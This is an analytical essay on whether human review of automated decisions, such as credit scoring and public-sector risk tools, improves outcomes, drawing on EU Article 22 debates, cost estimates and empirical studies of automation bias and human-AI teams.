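Fairness requires an organisation to treat like cases alike, and people are not very good at this. Huq's main example is criminal sentencing in the US federal courts, where guidelines worked as a simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply. One study found they doubled, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

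This was not a test of AI, and judges may have used their new freedom to consider facts that the guidelines left out. But if courts assign cases at random, judges should see much the same mix of defendants, so a persistent gap between their average sentences probably comes from the judges themselves. A bank with hundreds of loan officers would have a similar problem, since the electrician's loan for her van could depend on which officer handled her file. A fixed scoring model always gives the same score to the same data.

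However, a model can only be consistent about what is in its data. If one applicant took seven months of parental leave and another had no customers for seven months, the model may wrongly treat them alike. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often favour what can be counted over qualitative facts, and that this changes the nature of the decision. They therefore do not accept that human failings justify leaving decisions to machines, although they acknowledge that people often review an algorithm's output badly.

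### Cost and delay

Suppose a large lender makes 20,000 decisions a day and the law requires a person to spend six minutes on each. The reviews would take 2,000 hours a day, which would require 250 reviewers working eight-hour days with no breaks, holidays or training. If a reviewer costs €40 an hour, the lender pays €80,000 a day, or €4 per decision.

The figure falls quickly if people review fewer cases. Assume the system refuses 30% of applicants, 1,000 applications a day are close to the cut-off, and 5% of those refused ask for a review. A borderline case takes 15 minutes to review, and a requested review takes 30 because the applicant sends new evidence.

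| Who gets a human review | Cases a day | Minutes each | Hours a day | Reviewers | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 250 | €80,000 |
| Everyone the system refuses | 6,000 | 6 | 600 | 75 | €24,000 |
| Applicants close to the cut-off | 1,000 | 15 | 250 | 32 | €10,000 |
| Refused applicants who ask | 300 | 30 | 150 | 19 | €6,000 |

Review on request is cheapest here mainly because 95% of refused applicants don't ask for it. If 40% asked, the lender would need 150 reviewers. If all of them did, it would need 375, which is more than it would need to look quickly at every application. Part of the saving therefore comes from wrongly refused applicants who never ask for a review. Reviewing only borderline cases could miss the electrician's, because a system that treats parental leave as a sign of a failing business may place the electrician far below the cut-off.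 Huq is sceptical even of a right to appeal limited to borderline cases, for the reasons that apply to Catherine and Elizabeth Taylor.

Six minutes may also be too short for a meaningful review. If each review took 30 minutes, the lender would need 1,250 people to review every decision. Having to pay that many reviewers would give it a strong incentive to let them rubber-stamp the decisions, and applicants would then bear the cost of human review without benefiting from it.

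Hiring too few reviewers delays decisions. If the lender hires 200 people for the six-minute reviews instead of 250, they finish 16,000 files a day and leave 4,000 unreviewed. After ten working days, 40,000 applicants are waiting, and a new applicant faces a wait of two and a half days. After ten weeks, the wait is twelve and a half days. Most of those waiting are applicants the system would have approved at once.

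### Access and privacy

An extra €4 hardly matters on a €15,000 loan, but it might make a €100 loan unprofitable. Advice is a clearer case because human advice takes longer. Someone with €2,000 to invest can't sensibly pay an adviser €300. If the law required an adviser to approve every automated recommendation, many such customers would get no advice. Huq mentions Woebot, a free automated therapist that some users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

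Supporters of a requirement can object that without one, the poor will get automated services and the rich will get human ones. That is a real danger where a human service already exists. A welfare office has to decide claims whether or not it uses AI, so removing its staff takes away human help that claimants already have. The argument that AI widens access is much stronger for new services that people couldn't otherwise afford.

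Human review also reduces privacy, because the reviewer has to read the file. The electrician's bank statements could show an officer that she pays for a fertility clinic, gambles or has left her husband, and in a small town the officer might know him. Huq suggests that people's dignity may sometimes depend on protection from human scrutiny, particularly for welfare claimants, who already face stigma. Keeping employees out of the file prevents them from gossiping about what it contains, but it doesn't protect her from the bank itself, which still holds the data. The privacy objection is mainly an argument for letting people choose whether a human reviews their case. In the staffing example, reviewing every decision would expose the finances of 20,000 people a day to reviewers, while review on request would expose only those of the 300 who asked.

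### What business groups and law-and-economics critics want from Article 22

Business groups in the debate over the EU's Digital Omnibus mostly ask for less than Huq does. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, argues in *Making the General Data Protection Regulation More Effective* (2026) that regulators' narrow reading of "necessary" often prevents online contracts and automated handling of insurance claims. Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, also complains of restrictive readings.

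BusinessEurope's *Ensuring Effective Burden Reduction in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the aim as efficient automation for routine processes, with human oversight for critical cases. Article 22 already makes a similar distinction, because it covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But the litigation over a €10-a-month phone contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests that it is unclear when decisions about small contracts are covered, so businesses have some reason to want clarity.

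In June, eleven national business federations, including those of Germany, France and Italy, asked for Article 22 to become a permission based on three explicit legal grounds. According to SPCR's *Joint Business Statement* (2026), they would leave the article's safeguards, including the right to human intervention, unchanged. They therefore resist prior human review but accept human review on request.

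Insurance Europe (2026) defends the Commission's proposal by arguing that it removes no safeguards. The proposal does keep the rights people have after a decision, but a narrow exception is also a safeguard because it stops machines from making some decisions alone. EDRi fears that automation would become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and that human intervention would be a formality.

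Two of BusinessEurope's other proposals would also weaken review on request. It wants an automated decision to be lawful under the GDPR if the company complies with the AI Act's due-diligence duties and has a legitimate interest. But the Act's rules on supervision don't entitle the electrician to a review of her own case. BusinessEurope also wants companies to be able to reject requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection, the kind of limit that worried the trade unions' researchers.

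In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) objects to giving regulators more power to interpret the law. Barczentewicz, who works with ICLE, a research centre that applies law and economics to technology policy, considers the Commission's change to "necessary" the most useful part of its rewrite of Article 22. The Council's May draft moved that change into a recital and asked the EDPB to specify criteria for decisions based on profiling. Barczentewicz argues that the regulators whose broad readings made reform necessary would gain more power, through guidelines that companies generally can't challenge in court. ICLE wants regulators to be required to weigh all the rights and interests their guidance affects.

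This demand is reasonable because a data protection authority hears from people whom a machine wrongly refused, and rarely from those who would have liked a faster or cheaper loan. But strict readings also come from the courts, as when the Court of Justice settled in *SCHUFA* that Article 22 is a prohibition.

### The person wrongly refused

The electrician can reply that the system's average accuracy doesn't get her a van. Huq answers that an error doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged her, and that what matters is whether the system that judged her was flawed. Criminal courts, for example, require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, and so accept that they will sometimes convict innocent people.

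Replacing an AI tool with human decisions can also harm people, and these victims are harder to see. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. Families whose defective pipes stayed in the ground may never know that the tool would have found them. Similarly, if loan officers make more mistakes than a model, replacing the model with officers helps some applicants but harms a larger number of others.

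But the electrician wants a person to look at her case after the model has refused her, which the bank can do without scrapping the model. Whether this reduces errors depends on the reviewers. Suppose that 60 of the 300 people who ask for a review each day were wrongly refused. If reviewers correct 45 of those mistakes and wrongly approve 30 of the other 240 applicants, there are 15 fewer errors a day. If they correct the same 45 but wrongly approve 60, there are 15 more.

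Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Criminal courts demand so much evidence because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one. A lender or a welfare office might similarly accept some undeserved approvals to spare people wrongful refusals. Huq warns that these approvals can also harm people, since releasing the wrong defendant can lead to a violent crime and paying a benefit to the wrong person may leave less for someone in need. This concern is serious for bail but much weaker for a €15,000 loan, where the bank bears most of the loss and can charge for the risk.

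### Who pays for the errors

Companies that save money by dropping human review don't bear the full cost of their errors. If the bank wrongly refuses the electrician, it might lose €1,500 in profit on the loan, while she loses €6,000 in work she can't reach without a van. Spending €2,000 on reviews to prevent one such mistake would be worthwhile for the two together, but not for the bank. Public bodies can have the same problem. Huq notes that agencies may have a financial incentive to leave flawed records uncorrected.

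Supporters of standards for results would answer that the law should make the bank pay for its errors. If the bank owed her €6,000, it would have good reason to prevent the mistake, whether by hiring reviewers, asking applicants about gaps in their income or rebuilding its model. A duty to employ reviewers gives it much less reason to make sure they catch errors.

This reply depends on somebody detecting the errors. When a bank refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid, so the bank's records don't show which refusals were wrong. A regulator could require banks to lend to a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see how many repay, but that would cost money and some of the loans would fail. Even then, a bank would learn how often it is wrong but not which other people it had wrongly refused, so it wouldn't know whom to compensate.

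## The case for demanding proof that human review works

Requiring human involvement can leave people worse off than having no requirement if it lets an organisation keep a bad system because an employee signs the results. Suppose the electrician's bank tells its regulator that a loan officer must confirm every refusal. The regulator stops worrying about the scoring model, and nobody finds out that the officers confirm practically everything, including the refusal of her loan. People who take the third position conclude that an organisation should get legal credit for human review only if it can show that the review improves outcomes. They don't object to human review itself, and some want reviewers to have far more time and power.

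### Green's survey of 41 policies

A detailed version of this argument comes from Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial US risk scores, which criminal courts and a child-welfare agency use. The documents ask different things of the human:

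- Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen emphasise discretion, meaning that a judge or social worker remains free to override the score.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. The person should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the other relevant information. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely.

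The first of two flaws Green alleges is that the policies assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. On Green's reading of the research, people are bad at this, and neither discretion nor explanations reliably fix the problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, yet they ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making a prediction from scratch.

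The other flaw is that oversight rules make faulty algorithms look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. Austria's employment service similarly praised the precision of its algorithm for job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public raised concerns. The researcher M.C. Elish compares the employee nearest the decision to a car's crumple zone, because that person can take the blame when something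 goes wrong.

Neither the survey of policies nor the cases of officials using human oversight as a defence show how many agencies would have dropped a bad algorithm if they had been unable to point to a human, so the size of the second problem is unknown. Green also argues that some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even if the humans overseeing them caught every error, an objection that no test of reviewers could answer.

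### Approval before use

Green would replace this trust in individual reviewers with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing. It would check whether the use crosses a "red line" that rules it out, how much individual judgement the decision needs, and how trustworthy the algorithm is for the stakes involved. A trustworthy algorithm can decide mostly alone when little judgement is needed, and too much human involvement may make things worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm may assist only if research shows it helps.

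Where people and the algorithm would work together, the agency would have to test the combination. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on members of the public to find problems, then running experiments with the officials who would use the system, and continuing to monitor it after launch. The agency would start by presuming that human oversight doesn't work and would have to produce evidence that it does.

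It would then publish the report and wait for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology. The approval step is hard to apply to a bank, which has no elected council, though a financial regulator could review the evidence instead. The testing step transfers well, and Green notes that much of the analysis also applies outside government.

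### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if it is essentially automatic and the human in it only rubber-stamps the results. One example is the partly self-driving car. Drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately, which is too slow if a crash is three seconds away. Another is border control, where an EU guard has 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller. Police who receive a tip from an algorithm that analyses passenger records are unlikely to ignore it, partly because each search also helps to test the algorithm. The claim about police rests partly on Wagner's conversations with people who know the work, so it is weaker than the evidence on driving. The third example is Facebook's outsourced moderators, who had a few seconds for each item while another algorithm checked their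 consistency. Reviewers with only seconds to decide still have the same problem, though the technology has changed since 2019.

Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation: the person has little time, lacks the right qualifications, gets little support with demanding work, has to adapt to the system rather than the reverse, can't see all the relevant information, has no real authority to change the result, or carries a lot of legal liability. The last is less intuitive, but it suggests that the organisation put the person there to take the blame. Wagner wants the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automated systems too, so that companies gain nothing by adding a powerless human.

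Wagner also expects a reviewer with real authority to disagree with the machine regularly, and treats rare disagreement as a warning. Green is more wary of overrides, because they often make decisions worse. Both can be right. Suppose a loan officer overrides 1% of refusals. If those were the only wrong refusals, she made no mistakes. If 10% of refusals were wrong, she missed at least nine-tenths of the errors. Her override rate is the same in both cases, so it is little evidence of how well she reviews unless somebody knows which refusals were wrong.

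### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Nobody can judge whether a reviewer succeeds without knowing what the reviewer is for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers rarely specify this, and identify nine jobs a human may have. The table adds the kind of evidence that would suit each.

| Job | What the person is there to do | Evidence that would suit it |
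|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt results to unusual circumstances, counter bias | Fewer wrong decisions |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Emergency drills |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Whether the reasons match what actually drove it |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | How those people say the organisation treated them |
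| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Whether the person had the power, information and time to decide |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Presence alone |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Whether the delay gives anyone time to object |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Whether the job survives |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Whether customers get the help they need |

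One employee can do several of these jobs, but each requires different powers. An officer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains a refusal to the electrician must understand the score but doesn't need the power to reverse the refusal. Crootof and colleagues warn that professions often defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors. If accuracy were the real aim, a better algorithm might achieve it just as well.

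Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the human reviewer's job, or to make companies state it. Regulators would then not fault a reviewer for failing at a task she was never given. But a bank whose officers catch no errors could claim that they are there to protect customers' dignity. Crootof and colleagues anticipate this and suggest fines, or a presumption of bad faith in litigation, for companies that misdescribe the role. A low detection rate doesn't refute the dignity argument, but a bank that relies on that argument shouldn't also tell customers that its officers protect them from mistakes.

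### Judging review by its effects

Recent work increasingly defines good oversight by its results. Under Europe's data protection guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change a decision. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. These definitions are much stricter than the guidelines, but the paper states that it offers no legal interpretation, so a bank doesn't break the law merely by failing to meet them.

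The paper's example is HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the score, which the EDPS presents as automation bias. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of bias on its own, because officers should agree with a score that is usually right. Assessing their review requires knowing what they did when the score was wrong.

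The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, sets three levels of ambition. *Handover* is the lowest, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. *Error detection* requires the person to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. *Synergy* also requires them to leave good outputs alone, well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

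The framework also helps identify why a review fails. The reviewer needs to have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act on it, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment. If the officer's screen shows "irregular income" without dates, she may miss the electrician's parental leave however careful she is. Gaube and colleagues turned these points into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility in a way that could let each leave the problem to the other. These trials suggest that the template is useful for planning, but they didn't measure whether oversight reduced harm.

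In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea of greenwashing to describe people who mention a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without saying what the human achieves. They trace the loop to remotely controlled machines, where sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back. A person who glances at a credit score has no such loop. They advise asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anybody has evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, they consider humanwashing likely. That conclusion goes a little too far for a small firm that has never measured its reviewers' effect, but the questions are good ones to put to a company that advertises its reviewers.

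An organisation can also test whether its reviewers have the powers it claims. For *controllability*, it can run an unannounced drill and time how long the system keeps sending refusals after an analyst orders it to stop. For *authority*, it can check whether managers reverse or punish staff who override the score. For *contestability*, it can submit appeals containing decisive new evidence and see whether the results change. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers similar points, including the power to halt a whole system without reprisals. It is a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a compliance test, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful for companies too.

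### A test with inserted wrong cases

The checklist also recommends slipping artificial anomalies into operators' work and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. This could become a workable way to prove that human review works. At the electrician's bank, an auditor would prepare 200 loan applications that the system appears to have refused. In 100 of them, the refusal is wrong for a reason the auditor knows, such as a misplaced decimal point, a debt belonging to someone with the same name, or parental leave that the bank's own policy says to ignore. The other 100 refusals are sound. The errors should be mistakes of fact or policy, because nobody knows whether a real applicant the bank refused would have repaid.

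The auditor mixes these files into the officers' ordinary queues over several weeks and makes sure no letters go out for them. For each file, the bank records whether the officer noticed the problem, whether she overrode the refusal, how long she took, and whether her override stood.

The sound refusals are essential. Suppose the officers reverse 70 of the 100 wrong refusals and 10 of the 100 sound ones, which looks like a good result. In the real queue, however, perhaps only 5% of refusals are wrong. Out of 1,000 refusals, the officers would then correct 35 of the 50 wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 95 of the 950 sound ones. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

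*p × d > (1 − p) × f*

where *p* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong refusals that reviewers reverse, and *f* is the share of sound refusals that they reverse. With *p* at 5% and *d* at 70%, *f* has to stay below about 3.7%. The bank might still defend a rate of 10% if it considered a wrongful refusal at least 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful approval. It would also need an estimate of *p*, which it could get by having experts re-examine a random sample of real refusals, including some that officers had confirmed.

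Each of the four measures can mislead:

- *Detection* covers only the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of. Artificial files may look artificial, and if errors suddenly become more common, officers may become more alert than they normally are.
- *Overrides* can be rare because the system is good or because the officers are passive. They can also be rare because officers see the error but are afraid to act, so the bank should let them record doubts separately.
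- *Time per case* shows how long a file was open, not whether anyone read it. An average of six minutes can conceal a few long reviews and hundreds of ten-second ones. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can read three months of bank statements in ten seconds.
- *Whether overrides stand* depends on who checks them. If nobody does, they all stand, including the bad ones. If a manager always sides with the score, good overrides disappear and officers learn to stop making them.

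The EDPS also suggests testing operators' decisions without the system. If officers approve the electrician's file when they see no score and refuse it when they see a low one, the score is swaying them. If they refuse it both times, they may need better training or a better policy on parental leave.

### Cost, thresholds and failed tests

A large lender can do this cheaply. At six minutes a file and €40 an hour, reviewing 200 test files takes 20 hours and costs €800, plus the auditor's work. This would be harder for a credit union with one loan officer, because 200 extra files would swamp her and she would soon notice them. Testing her on only 20 wrong cases would give a very imprecise result. If she caught 14 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, while catching 140 out of 200 would narrow the range to about 63% to 76%. Crootof and colleagues, who take railways,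 nuclear power and medical devices as models of good regulation, concede that such heavy and costly rules may be less warranted where lives are not at risk.

Small lenders could share the burden of testing. The company that sells the scoring model could supply test files, and a trade association could pool results from many lenders, although pooled results wouldn't show that one officer approves everything. The EDPS accepts lighter oversight for lower risks, so the law could also exempt small firms from the test when little is at stake. For serious decisions, a firm that can't afford any proof could still employ a reviewer, but it would have to treat its decisions as automated and provide the safeguards that automated decisions require.

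The lack of an agreed threshold is a more serious objection. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that legal requirements for oversight are difficult to turn into testable criteria. Even under Colorado's presumption, employers must show how a manager reviewed a case, not whether the review reduced errors. A fixed pass mark, such as catching 80% of wrong cases, would also tempt companies to insert wrong cases that are easy to catch.

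Comparing the bank's decisions with and without the reviewer works better than setting a pass mark, and the formula above measures whether she improves them. The answer still depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful approval, which no experiment can settle. A regulator would have to choose a figure for each kind of decision and defend it publicly. That is uncomfortable, but banks already make the same choice privately whenever they set a cut-off score.

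If the reviewers fail, the test doesn't show whether to remove them or the system. Michigan's automated search for unemployment fraud shows why it would be dangerous to assume that the reviewers should go. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong when no human took part, and 44% when one did. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole difference. But a 44% error rate is terrible for people accused of fraud, and removing the reviewers could have made it far worse. The right response was to stop using the system to accuse people until it worked.

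Green's questions about judgement and trustworthiness help with this choice. If the system does well alone and reviewers only add mistakes, the organisation should remove them from routine decisions and keep people for appeals and supervision. A system that does badly alone needs repair or removal, and the EDPS likewise says that a system needing frequent human intervention shouldn't be deployed. Often the easiest next step is to change the reviewers' working conditions and test again. Officers who miss parental leave in a two-minute review may notice it if they have ten minutes, or may need only a screen that shows the dates. In the meantime, the bank shouldn't be able to cite their signatures as a safeguard.

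## Whether reviewers correct AI errors

Reviewers reduce the number of wrong decisions only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. This depends on their skill, how often the system is wrong, and which of its decisions they look at. The best-known experiments, from before 2025, tested simpler systems than many organisations now use. Newer studies have mostly had similar findings.

### The error threshold

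Rearranging the condition from the test with inserted wrong cases shows how error-prone a system must be before a given reviewer improves on it. If the system gets a share *e* of its yes-or-no decisions wrong, and the reviewer reverses a share *d* of the wrong decisions and a share *f* of the correct ones, review lowers the total number of errors only if

*e > f / (d + f)*

For example, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors and wrongly overturns 3% of correct decisions has a threshold of about 9.1%. The table shows her effect on 1,000 decisions by systems of different quality. All figures are hypothetical.

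| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 45 | 25.5 | 130.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 29.7 | 36.7 |

She is equally good at her job in all three rows, but as the system improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. To prevent more errors than she introduces with the best of these systems, she would have to overturn fewer than one in 330 correct decisions while still catching 30% of the errors. That might be hard, because the mistakes a good system still makes may be the hardest to see. If a legislature sensibly requires prior review of a mediocre system, the same duty could therefore increase errors some years later, once the system has improved.

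The bank can change the result by choosing which decisions she sees. Suppose the system gets 5% of decisions wrong, or 50 in every 1,000, and the bank can pick out 100 decisions that contain half of those errors. The error rate among those 100 is 25%, well above her threshold. If she reviews only them, she corrects 7.5 errors and adds 2.25, so the total falls from 50 to about 45 instead of rising to 63.5. She also reads a tenth as many files. But nobody looks at the other 25 errors, so the bank would need to check a random sample of the remaining files to learn what its selection misses.

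People who request a review select themselves in a similar way. If a fifth of the applicants who challenge a refusal are right, the reviewer is working above her threshold even if the system is very accurate overall. This is a good argument for review on request, and it doesn't get weaker as systems improve, as long as the people with good cases are the ones who ask.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. The experiment covered one task and one model and didn't test any reviewers, so it doesn't show how much oversight would improve if cases were selected better. But it suggests that an inspector should ask to see both the rule for selecting cases and the reviewers' qualifications.

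### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias includes following a wrong recommendation and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Algorithm aversion* is ignoring a system's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment, often because one has seen it make a mistake. Automation bias lowers *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, while algorithm aversion raises *f*, the share of correct outputs that they overturn.

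Whether reviewers trust an algorithm too much or too little may depend on the task. In a review of earlier research, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where somebody could in principle know the right answer, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used predictions of what people will do. A credit decision is a prediction, so a bank shouldn't assume that its loan officers will trust the score too much. Green found evidence that judges in US courts regularly depart from algorithmic advice, typically for the worse.

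The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals on hiring and lending, the kind of decisions that Article 14 of the AI Act covers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

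About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Participants who decided alone favoured women, but the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

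These results look like automation bias, but Gaudeul and colleagues describe them as algorithm aversion, and the two descriptions are compatible. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They often overrode the AI, but they did not target their overrides at its discrimination, and when its advice did influence them, it moved them towards whatever the AI favoured.

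That is a poor combination for oversight. A reviewer who overturns right and wrong outputs equally often has a threshold of 50%, so she helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time. The experiment didn't measure *d* and *f* directly, and it was artificial in some ways. Participants had only a few euros at stake, knew only six things about each applicant, and couldn't call anyone to ask about a gap in their income. Still, they were experienced people doing a version of their own job. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the project, concludes that fairness requires more than human checks.

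In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, participants' choices mirrored the bias in AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, four of whom had equal credentials, after seeing recommendations with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control how biased it was. This makes the cause clear, but we learn less about how recruiters treat a tool they have used for a year.

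People can also be selective about which advice they accept. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They showed no general automation bias. But they tended to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. This fits the wider pattern Gaudeul and colleagues describe, in which people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe. A bank that looked only at its officers' overall override rate would miss this, because an officer could override 5% of refusals and still make nearly all of those overrides for applicants who resemble her.

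### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of the older evidence, suggests that adding a person usually helps only if that person is good at the task. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23; 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For decisions between fixed options, which most reviewers face, the figure was −0.27.

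The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In a set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues single out, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks, and the researchers used the same interface and the same pool of participants for both. The task made all the difference:

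| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The system's error rate was 27% in both cases, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who were good at identifying birds could also tell when to distrust the AI, while those who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews overrode it at the wrong times. This is a problem for laws that require people to review predictions, and it supports Green's objection to having staff check a system that predicts better than they do.

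The average may not apply directly to a bank. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the tasks may not resemble real work. The comparison with the better of the two also assumes that an organisation could let the AI decide alone, which the law may forbid. And an experiment in which people see only what the AI sees can't show what a loan officer would learn by phoning the applicant.

Newer AI has not changed this pattern so far. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date by finding new studies, extracting their results and recalculating the estimates. It covers almost none of the same experiments as Vaccaro and colleagues' work and concentrates on more recent ones, many of them with generative AI. It also found that people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. *Quantifying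 Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out that most research measures only this net effect and treats skill as a single thing. Being good at a task and being good at doing it with an AI may be different abilities. If so, a bank that chose its best loan officers as reviewers could still get worse results than it expected.

### Evidence from child protection

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors on the job comes from a technical fault in a child-welfare screening tool. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving the staff who screen calls about possible child abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, but workers could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed. It later turned out that the system had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, often by reading a family's history as zero, so workers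 sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data on 11,802 referrals to study how workers had responded to these errors.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The visits that followed suggest they chose well, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and only 15% of the rest.

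De-Arteaga and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence against full automation, but the evidence has limits. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have produced, even if it was right about the child. More than half of the wrongly labelled families still got an investigation, though some may have needed one for reasons the score didn't measure. The study was also retrospective, so the researchers couldn't vary the conditions to see which ones mattered.

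They do offer plausible reasons for the workers' success. The workers could open the county's original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and they were free to disagree with it. A loan officer who sees only a score cannot check it against the original records. Even with the full file, the officer might not help the electrician, because the bank recorded her seven-month gap correctly but misunderstood what it meant.

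A randomised trial in another US county, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), has since followed 4,681 children reported to child protection. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random selection of families they could also consult a risk score based on past records. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall.

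The teams had not simply picked the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history, and that they spent more of the discussion on who had custody and what had changed recently. The benefits were largest in complicated cases, including those where the team had written that something was unclear.

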